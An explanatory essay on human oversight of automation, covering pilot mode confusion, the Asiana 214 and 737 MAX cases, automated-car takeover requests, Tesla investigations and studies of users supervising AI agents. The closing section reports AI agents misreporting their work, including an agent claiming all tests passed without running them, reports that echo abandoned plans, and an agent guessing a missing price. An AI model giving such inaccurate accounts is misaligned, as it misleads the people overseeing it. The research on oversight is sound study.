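The evidence that skills fade without practice is stronger for some skills than for others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. People need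 these mental skills to notice when a system departs from its intended behaviour, so the finding weakens Bainbridge's premise less than it first appears to.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could account for some of the decline, but it fits Bainbridge's premise.

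People may not need to rebuild their picture of the process after short periods of automation. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues alternated ten minutes of automation on one task with ten minutes of manual work. They found no significant loss when people returned to manual control. The groups had only six people each, and ten minutes is a short time, so the result is weak evidence about an operator who has been watching for weeks.

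Finally, Bainbridge's argument assumes that a person has to take over. If engineers can build a verified backup, the machine can handle some failures by itself, as the fighter aircraft did when it recovered while its pilot was unconscious. The argument applies fully where there is no such backup, as in most uses of language models.

### Whether more automation makes the rare failure costlier

People may also cope worse with a failure when the system had been doing more of the job. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall farther. The degree of automation is separate from its reliability. A medical system might flag an abnormal reading, diagnose the cause, recommend a dose or give the dose itself, and it could be equally reliable in each case.

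Pooled results from 18 experiments support the claim on average. A higher degree of automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse performance after it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). People also tended to know less about what was going on when the system did more (−0.29).

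The trade-off seemed steepest where the automation began to choose actions instead of only analysing information. Crossing that boundary had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a breakdown, although the figure appears to come from just two experiments. One plausible reason is that choosing an action keeps a person thinking about the situation. A doctor who reads an AI's analysis and picks the treatment herself still has to think the case through, but she may not do so if the system picks it.

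The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured how people coped after a breakdown, and three of those found no effect. Most participants were students. The pooled analysis recorded whether each difference was statistically significant but not how large it was, so it cannot show how much performance was lost. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then looked for the trade-off with professional operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find it.

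A higher degree of automation can still be the better choice even if each failure costs more. Suppose a failure costs £1,000 with a system that only advises and £3,000 with one that acts, because the user takes longer to recover. If the advisory system fails once in 1,000 uses and the one that acts fails once in 10,000, failures cost an average of £1 per use with the advisory system and 30p with the one that acts. If both failed equally often, failures would cost three times as much with the system that acts, and the choice would depend on how much routine work it saved.

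### Mode labels that pilots look at and miss

The cases so far have mostly involved faults that nobody announced. Aircraft provide a case that is harder to explain, because pilots can miss a correct label in plain view. An autopilot has many modes, and it can respond differently to the same input depending on its mode. Short labels on the pilot's main display show which modes are active.

On a Boeing 747-400, for example, an autopilot in the mode labelled "VNAV PTH" begins the descent at the planned point, but in "VNAV ALT" it holds its altitude and flies past that point. The two labels differ by three letters, and the aircraft flies level in both modes during the cruise.

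Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) studied how pilots deal with failures in systems that usually work. *What's it doing now* (Mumaw, 2000) describes how ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flew an hour-long simulated trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles while a device tracked their eyes. The researchers created events that changed the aircraft's automation modes, and sometimes displayed a false mode label to see whether the pilot would notice. Afterwards they tested what the pilots knew about the modes.

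During the cruise, the experimenters put the aircraft in VNAV ALT. Mumaw and Billman report that only 4 of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in the right mode before the descent point. Of the other 16, nine looked at the wrong label and did nothing. Many pilots were surprised when the aircraft did not descend and could not explain why.

Pilots can miss the information on a label at several stages. They may never look at it, as seems to have happened with the remaining seven. Pilots look where they expect something to change, but some modes change without any action by the pilot. The panel for selecting a mode is also separate from the display that shows the active one, so a pilot who sees herself select a mode may assume that it is active.

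People may also look at something without noticing it. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999), almost half of the people following one part of the action in a video failed to see a person in a gorilla costume walk through the scene. A pilot who expects the usual label can miss an unusual one in the same way. Even a pilot who reads "VNAV ALT" correctly may not know what it implies for the descent. A flashing label might have helped the seven who didn't look, but it would not have helped a pilot who read the label and misunderstood it.

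### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 operated by Asiana Airlines struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. According to the NTSB, the US accident investigator, the pilot flying wanted to descend faster and selected a mode called flight level change. The altitude set on the panel was above the aircraft, so the automation began to climb instead. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which normally keeps the aircraft at the chosen speed, to "HOLD", a mode in which it does not control speed. The aircraft slowed to about 103 knots, against a target of 137.

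None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD. The pilot flying had not called out his mode selection, although the airline's procedures required it, and the pilot monitoring him was probably busy with the flaps, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). Even reading the label might not have been enough to alert them that the autothrottle would not control their speed. The automation was working as its designers intended, but the pilots expected something different. Roger Cox, an investigator on the case, recalls in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that all three believed the autothrottle should have engaged by itself and kept the selected speed.

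The cockpit also displayed the airspeed, so the crew missed the mode's effect as well as its name. The NTSB's probable cause finding, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, puts the crew's handling of the descent first and includes their poor monitoring of airspeed. It lists the automation's complexity and its inadequate description in manuals and training as contributing factors. According to WGBH's *NTSB* (2014), Asiana put more weight on the design and argued that the autothrottle should have kept maintaining a safe speed in HOLD. The two explanations can both be right, because pilots need to watch the speed more closely when a mode is confusing, but are less likely to do so if they wrongly trust the autothrottle to maintain it.

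One proposed display addresses the gap between the label and its meaning by drawing a green border around a value, such as airspeed, while the automation controls it. On the Asiana flight, the border around the airspeed would have disappeared, so a pilot checking the speed could have seen in the same place that the automation was no longer controlling it.

Adding people does not reliably prevent missed failures. Two pilots who each miss 20% of mode changes would both miss only 4% if their misses were independent, but if they always looked in the same places, the second would catch nothing that the first had missed. Pilots' attention is not independent. In a study of where both pilots look during an approach, the flying pilot looked at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level, for about 48 seconds with the autopilot on, compared with 213 with it off. The monitoring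 pilot's time on it also fell, from 59 seconds to 40, and both pilots looked more at the navigation display.

### An alert that did not work

An indicator can fail without anyone noticing, as Bainbridge's point about alarms implies. The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two readings disagreed. In May 2019 Boeing explained that the software had mistakenly tied this alert to an optional angle-of-attack gauge, so the alert could not appear on the roughly 80% of aircraft without the gauge.

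Boeing's engineers found the error in 2017, a few months after deliveries began. The company judged that it did not affect safety and planned to fix it in a later software update. Most airlines therefore flew with a broken alert that they believed was working. Pilots could not discover the problem in normal flight, because the display looks the same whether or not the alert works as long as the sensors agree.

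In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left-side sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The flight-control software relied on that sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A cockpit alert that could have warned of the faulty sensor never appeared. The alert might not have saved the aircraft, because the crew already had several other warnings, including disagreements in airspeed and altitude, and Boeing had not told pilots about the software that was moving the nose. But the same sensor had given false readings on the previous flight. Indonesia's investigators concluded that because the alert did not appear on that flight either, the crew could not report it, and the maintenance engineers lost a clue that would have pointed them to the sensor.

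Checking only the two sensors would not have revealed the defect, because the sensors and the comparison between them could both work while the message failed to reach the screen. Boeing could have found the defect before delivery by feeding two different readings into an aircraft without the optional gauge and checking whether the message appeared on the pilot's display.

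## Handing control back to a driver in time

A pilot who misses a mode change while cruising often has time to recover, but a driver who has to take over from an automated car on a motorway may have only a few seconds, and may have been reading a message just before.

### When a car needs its driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into levels. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and intervene when necessary, even if the car gives no warning. At level 3 the system monitors the road, so the driver may do something else but has to take over when the car requests it.

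A level 3 car therefore needs to detect when it is about to leave its operating context. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out the requirements for systems that drive a car on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the current one allows up to 130 km/h.

Automated driving can end because of a predictable event, such as reaching the driver's motorway exit, or an unpredictable one, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. The car must also hand over if a fault prevents it from meeting the regulation, or if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. Simple rules like those in the runway monitor can check many of these conditions.

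### The transition demand

The regulation calls the car's request a transition demand. The table shows what happens if the driver does not respond and the car stays at 130 km/h until it starts to brake.

| Time since the demand began | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual warning with a sound, a vibration or both, and keeps driving | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning and adds vibration if there was none | 144 m |
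| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts to stop by itself, with hazard lights on | 361 m |
| About 19 seconds | Comes to a standstill | 524 m |

At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres per second, so it travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. The last row assumes steady braking at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows at this stage. Stopping from 130 km/h at that rate takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres.

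This automatic stop is called the minimal risk manoeuvre. The car must stop in the safest place it can reach. That may be the hard shoulder if the car can change lanes by itself; otherwise it stops in its own lane. For this reason, the regulation allows speeds above 60 km/h only for cars that can change lanes during the manoeuvre. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting ten seconds.

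When the demand begins, the car must switch off any film or game on its built-in screens. To end the demand, the driver has to hold the wheel and either override the system, for instance by steering or braking, or appear attentive, which the car can detect from where the driver is looking.

For a predictable event, the car must make the demand early enough to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. In this example, that means at least 524 metres before the exit. For an unpredictable event, the car must make the demand as soon as it detects the problem, which may be too late for a ten-second handover. A car travelling at 130 km/h that detects a blocked lane 200 metres ahead will reach it in 5.5 seconds. The regulation therefore requires the system to be able to stop for a blocked lane by itself at any speed at which it operates.

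### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from a request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

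Comparisons within the same experiment give the best evidence of what makes drivers faster or slower. The rows for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, instead of less | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone, instead of not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request, instead of staying alert | +1.19 s |
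| Visual task without a handheld device, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover, instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound or vibration, instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s |

At 130 km/h, a car travels 48 metres in the extra 1.33 seconds that a driver holding a device takes to resume control. But a long takeover time is not always a bad sign. The highest average takeover time, 19.8 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. When drivers have plenty of time, they tend to check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before taking control.

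The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is a poor guide to whether ten seconds is enough, because it leaves out people who never responded, and crashes depend on the slowest drivers. Groups with longer average times also varied more (a correlation of 0.82). Nearly all the studies took place in simulators, and most participants had to take over more than once, which makes people faster. One earlier review judged that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds, and another that 10 seconds seems adequate. Zhang and colleagues consider their data unsuitable for setting a safe limit.

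The effect of traffic is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues found that it added about half a second to takeover times, but *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links heavier traffic to shorter times.

### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

Many of these studies record a takeover when the driver turns the wheel by 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. A driver can do either without knowing what is in the next lane. Some experiments found that drivers who were short of time or mentally overloaded responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

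The speed and quality of a takeover also have partly different causes. According to *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review of earlier research, the available time, practice, handheld tasks and silent failures affect how soon people take over. How well they control the car afterwards depends on those factors plus trust, fatigue and alcohol. A tired driver may therefore take the wheel about as quickly as a rested one but then drive worse.

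Drivers can look back at the road quickly without being any safer. Louw et al. (2016) had 75 drivers supervise a level 2 system in a simulator. Some had fog on the screen or an extra task to draw their attention away from driving. When prompted to attend to a developing event, the groups looked at different places at first, but the difference disappeared within a second. The groups did not differ in crash outcomes. Drivers who crashed in the first critical event moved their eyes erratically.

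*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports that drivers supervising a Level 2 system did not consistently look at hazards later than when they drove manually, but they started to brake or steer significantly later.

Even a prompt response can come too late. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people in a simulator drove through a bend that the level 2 steering could not manage. They took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to steer, partly because they first had to get their hands to the wheel. All of them ended up in the oncoming lane.

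### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

The clearest case of drivers watching the road but failing to act comes from a test track in Sweden. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers. In two of them, 76 drivers supervised a car that followed another car for 30 minutes and seemed to drive itself reliably, though a person in the back seat was driving it. The lead car then suddenly changed lanes, revealing a stationary car (an inflatable dummy) or a garbage bag. The supervised car neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object.

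All the drivers knew that they had to supervise the car and that it might not handle an object in its lane. Sixty of them had learned this in classroom training. The car also reminded them to watch the road if they looked away for too long or too often, and 30 drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. These measures kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but the drivers who crashed were looking at the object when they crashed.

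Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used the recordings to find when each driver looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. Drivers who crashed were generally later at every step, and some never touched the wheel. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded.

Drivers had little time to act once the object came into full view about 60 metres ahead. A car at 70 km/h, the top speed in the test, covers that distance in 3.1 seconds. Stopping from that speed with hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, takes about 24 metres, so a driver who relied on the brakes alone had less than 2 seconds to press the pedal. However, drivers could have seen the object earlier, when it was visible for about 3 seconds from roughly 200 metres away before the lead car hid it again.

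Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. Victor and colleagues conclude that a driver must understand the need to act as well as look at the threat. These drivers failed mainly at interpretation, a step between detection and action. They had the object in view and knew the car's limits in general, but did not apply that knowledge to the object.

The evidence that too much trust caused the crashes is weaker. Only drivers who reported high trust crashed, but they rated their trust afterwards, when a crash could have affected their memory of what they had expected. About 70% of those who crashed had also paid little visual attention to the road during the preceding half hour, so inattention may have contributed. Some drivers may also have assumed that the test staff sitting behind them would step in.

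### Displays of the car's uncertainty

A display could show that the system is becoming less confident before the driver has to take over. In 2013 Helldin and colleagues had 59 Swedish drivers use a simulated automated car in snow. One group saw a continuous display of how confident the system was that it could drive in those conditions. These drivers took control faster on average than the other group when they had to, even though they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less.

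Beller and colleagues tested a simpler design in the same year, a symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. Drivers who had the symbol kept a larger safety margin when the automation failed and trusted the system more than drivers without it. Showing uncertainty improved drivers' responses in both experiments, but its effect on trust differed.

A display in the driver's peripheral vision may do less to speed up a takeover. Zhang and colleagues found that lights showing the state of the automation or the surroundings had almost no average effect on takeover time. Such lights could still help drivers choose a better response.

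Any display of this kind depends on the system's estimate of its own reliability. If a car cannot detect a stationary object, its display has no basis for showing more doubt when one appears. The display could permanently warn that the car does not handle stationary objects, but the drivers in Sweden had been told that in advance.

### Watching the driver

Driver-attention monitoring checks the driver instead of the automation. A camera can follow the driver's eyes and head, and a sensor in the steering column can measure force on the wheel. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* describes a 2018 crash in Arizona that shows why this may be necessary. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while the backup driver was watching television on her phone.

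Under the UN regulation, a car at level 3 has to check that the driver is available to take over. It must detect at least two signs of this within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it finds fewer than two, it warns the driver, and it makes a transition demand if the warning continues for 15 seconds.

These limits can add up to a long delay. If a driver loses consciousness just after the car has recorded enough signs of availability, the car might take 30 seconds to start the warning, another 15 to make the demand, 10 more to start braking and 9 to stop. At 130 km/h, it would travel about 2.1 kilometres in those 64 seconds. A good monitor would detect closed eyes much sooner, and the car can still drive itself during this time, but it could meet something it cannot handle before it stops.

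Monitoring has a different weakness at level 2, where the driver is supposed to watch the road all the time. It can detect that a driver is looking at a phone, but not that a driver who is watching the road wrongly expects the car to brake. The drivers in Sweden who crashed while looking at the object would have passed a check of where they were looking, and some would also have passed a check of their hands.

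False alarms are a problem too. In interviews reported in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Tesla drivers complained of warnings to put their hands on the wheel when their hands were already there. One said the car would switch the automation off because it detected no pressure from a resting hand. As with other alarms, drivers who often get false warnings may stop taking them seriously.

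Another approach is to let the person drive and have the computer step in only when an eye tracker shows that the driver is distracted. The driver then stays in practice and never has to supervise the computer for long, but loses most of the convenience of automation.

### What US regulators found at Tesla

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigated how Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system, keeps drivers attentive. It found that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars. Tesla updated the software to make alerts more prominent and add further checks on the driver. In April 2024, after crashes in cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

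The other investigation is about whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which the driver has to supervise despite its name, warns the driver when its camera images degrade. Tesla began removing radar in 2021 and introduced software to detect when glare, fog or dust was affecting the cameras. NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, which Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes as the step that typically precedes a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

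By then NHTSA had identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, so the driver got either no warning or one that came too late to use. In several of these crashes, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

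Tesla started work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if it had been installed at the time. When NHTSA published its summary, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

The investigation doesn't show how often the software fails overall. NHTSA looked at crashes, so it would have missed cases where a warning came in time and the driver took over safely. It also suspects that it missed some crashes because of gaps in Tesla's data.

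The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information with a deadline of 12 August. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek's coverage, says that NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. If that is accurate, the change conflicts with the results of the experiments on takeover requests, in which drivers responded more than a second later to a visual signal alone than to one with sound.

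### Stopping without the driver

Victor and colleagues conclude from the crashes they studied that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to take an active part. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues that people unfairly hold drivers responsible for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided, since supervising automation for long periods makes them less able to respond in time.

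The minimal risk manoeuvre partly meets the first demand. The driver gets a chance to take over, but the car has to stop by itself if nobody does. At SAE's level 4, a car within its operating context must always be able to reach a safe state without a driver's help.

A car that stops in a motorway lane is a hazard. A driver following at 130 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 136 metres to stop. In fog that limits the view to 100 metres, that driver would see the stationary car too late. The conditions that force an automated car to stop can therefore also make stopping more dangerous. Moving to the hard shoulder is safer, but the car needs sensors that cover the lanes beside and behind it, and the fault that made it stop may also affect those sensors.

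Needless stops also cause problems. One Tesla driver described the car braking from 80 to about 40 miles per hour on a clear day, apparently for no reason, and did not use the automation for about a month afterwards. Making cars stop at the first sign of uncertainty will probably prevent some crashes, but it may cause others and lead drivers to switch the system off.

An automatic stop also depends on the car detecting that something is wrong. In some of the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect that the cameras were degraded. A rule requiring the car to stop whenever its cameras are degraded would not have stopped those cars, because the same software would have had to trigger the stop. A separate sensor such as radar could provide an independent check, at extra cost. Without one, the driver remains the only backup for failures the car does not detect.

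## Whether users notice errors by AI agents

Someone who gives a task to an AI agent may do something else while it works. Most of what she can learn about the work afterwards comes from the agent's own account, whereas a driver supervising a self-driving car can at least see the road.

### What an agent shows its user

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that operates a web browser. Before the agent starts, the user sees its plan and can edit it. While the agent works, the interface lists each action with a short explanation, groups the actions under summaries, shows the browser live and saves screenshots. At the end, the user gets a final answer and a summary of how the agent reached it. Researchers call this record a trace.

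The software around the agent takes the screenshots and can log each action as it happens. The agent writes the plan, the explanations and the summary, and any of these can be wrong. In one session, according to the text of the trace, the agent had added three items to an online food order. The participant believed this, but the order in the browser contained only two of them.

### Defects that pass the checks

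*Looks Fine to Me*, the programming study mentioned earlier, had 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python. Each did six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. Participants had to pass an automatic check before handing in their work, and they knew that it covered only basic functionality. The check passed the silent defects but rejected the visible failures, with a comment that named the fault.

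Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. The table shows how far they got in their checking.

| What participants did | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic check | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
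| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 |

The last row leaves out one defect in each round that a participant fixed without a targeted check.

Nearly all participants checked something, but often not what would have revealed the error. In one task, the function had to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code would not necessarily have exposed this, and testing a cancelled charge would not have exposed it either. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. Participants therefore had to think of refunds as a possible problem before testing could help. In 5 of the 35 cases where participants produced evidence that exposed a defect, they still did not recognise the defect.

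In the second round participants checked about as often, but their checks were better targeted. Between the rounds they had seen how their first three solutions had performed, and one said that an unexpected failure made them suspect a trap. Users outside a laboratory rarely get such feedback, so the first-round figure is probably closer to everyday use. However, another participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. Success varied from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so neither round gives a general detection rate.

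Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to resolve it (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though the repair itself probably took up some of the difference. The six Python beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, while the seven advanced Python programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

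### Visible failures and what follows them

*Looks Fine to Me* reports that participants readily identified the visible failures, but the comparison with the silent failures was not fair. The failed check came with a comment naming the fault, and participants could not hand in their work until the check passed. The result shows that people respond to a signal that blocks their progress and explains why, but not how many would have noticed the same faults without the comment.

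A visible failure might also make people more careful with the next task. In interviews for the same study, one user said that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure. When a correct task came in between, they resolved only 1 of 11 (9%).

This would fit the research on complacency if a single success is enough to restore trust. But the 9% comes from six people, and one more catch would have doubled it. Overall, participants caught silent defects about equally often before a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%). The evidence that failures make users more alert, even briefly, is therefore weak.

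### Why a reasonable process persuades people

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both of the first two. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed what a child's ticket cost because it could not find the price, and only three participants noticed.

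In the second study, participants judged finished tasks using one of three summaries. When the agent's answer was wrong, they judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

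People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. For the aquarium question, a reasonable process is to find the price of the passes, find the ticket prices, multiply by four and subtract. That plan looks just as sensible if the agent guessed one of the prices. A user who reads the plan can judge whether the agent chose a good method, but not whether it carried out each step correctly.

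How much a reasonable process should reassure a user depends on how often the process also looks reasonable when the answer is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of an agent's answers are right, and that the process looks reasonable for 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer with a reasonable process is right is:

0.70 × 0.95 / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80) = 0.73

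The user has learned very little from seeing a process that looks reasonable, since the chance that the answer was right was already 70%. If the process looked reasonable for only 20% of wrong answers, that chance would rise to 92%. People may be used to colleagues who look confused when they make mistakes, but an agent can describe a bad run as fluently as a good one.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the ordinary trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

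When participants correctly identified an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one, though the difference could be due to chance. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 errors with each interface. Accuracy rose because participants wrongly rejected two correct answers with the old interface and none with the new one.

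However, their confidence in the answers they wrongly accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The checklist's green ticks may have contributed, because they also appeared beside requirements that the agent's text wrongly described as met.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Some websites try to cause errors, for example by pre-ticking a box that gives consent to share the visitor's data. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested 16 such tricks on 22 people. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight by watching recordings. Participants could pause the video, approve the agent's actions by letting the video continue, or object by skipping it.

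Supervising helped people avoid the trick in ten of Tang and colleagues' 16 tasks, fewer than the 14 they report. In two tasks, people avoided it less often when supervising, and in the other four, everybody avoided it in both conditions.

Part of the benefit probably came from the agent, because the study compared supervisors with people working alone. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If the recordings followed the same pattern, supervisors could avoid most of the 11 by letting the agent continue. The five tasks where it asked are a better test of supervision, although each percentage comes from only about 11 people.

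| Trick | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded consent question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Registration falsely presented as compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Supervising the agent also narrowed people's attention. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had chosen and overlooked manipulative claims about other products on the page. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did alone. Eight said they switched between the agent's written plan and the live page, and often missed the agent's actions while doing so. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

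People often avoided a trick without recognising it, because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. This habit gives some protection even against departures the user does not understand, but in everyday use it would probably also interrupt many harmless tasks.

### From transparency to oversight

The usual argument for traces is that users can oversee an agent if they can see what it does. That argument holds only if the trace is accurate and contains the error, and the user reads it and can judge what it means.

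In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 sessions. On average, a report mentioned about 9% of the actions. Some omission is inevitable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. More worryingly, the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions (a correlation of 0.55).

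Some claims had no support in the log. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. It is unclear how common such claims are. A language model classified 35% of claims as unsupported, but it agreed with human coding on only 56% of a sample, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from the 35% figure.

Reading the log instead of the report avoids these problems, but the log may not reveal the error either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, so an attentive reader might have caught it. The other 28% contained no such evidence. The errors typically started about a fifth of the way through, so a user who looked only at the last steps would often miss the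 cause. These figures are rough, because a language model classified the runs and nobody measured how well it agreed with human readers.

A list of actions is especially poor at showing what an agent failed to do. In the first Magentic-UI study, one task was to find all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website. In most of the wrong attempts, the agent never scrolled down to the recipes in the appetiser section. Even if every listed action was correct, the user would have to notice that one was missing.

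Many users do not read the whole trace. At ten seconds per action, a typical session of 59 actions would take about ten minutes to read. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following an agent too closely makes the user "more of a maintainer of AI". About 70% of the paper's survey respondents gave more attention to important or risky tasks, which is sensible if users can tell in advance which tasks are risky.

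Users also rely on shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, describes developers treating test results as guarantees that code is correct. This is risky, because the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* had passed their checks. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 69% of 16 participants said they manually double-check an AI's calculations, but calculations are among the easier things to check. People in the third Magentic-UI study often checked the arithmetic, or whether the text matched the screenshots, and missed an error elsewhere.

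Finally, the user must be able to judge the work, and she may have delegated it because she could not do it herself. The results for beginners in Python show how much this can matter. Even a knowledgeable user may have no single right answer to compare the work with. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted different calculations, such as one based on the average price or the highest. Users may also lose the ability to judge work by delegating it, much as Bainbridge argued that control-room operators lose their skills. One AI user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* felt that their coding skills were getting rusty because they generated everything with AI.

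Any of these conditions can fail, so giving users a trace does not ensure that they can oversee the agent. A trace is still useful for investigating an error that someone already suspects, and for that purpose an automatic log is better evidence than the agent's summary.

### Directing attention to particular steps

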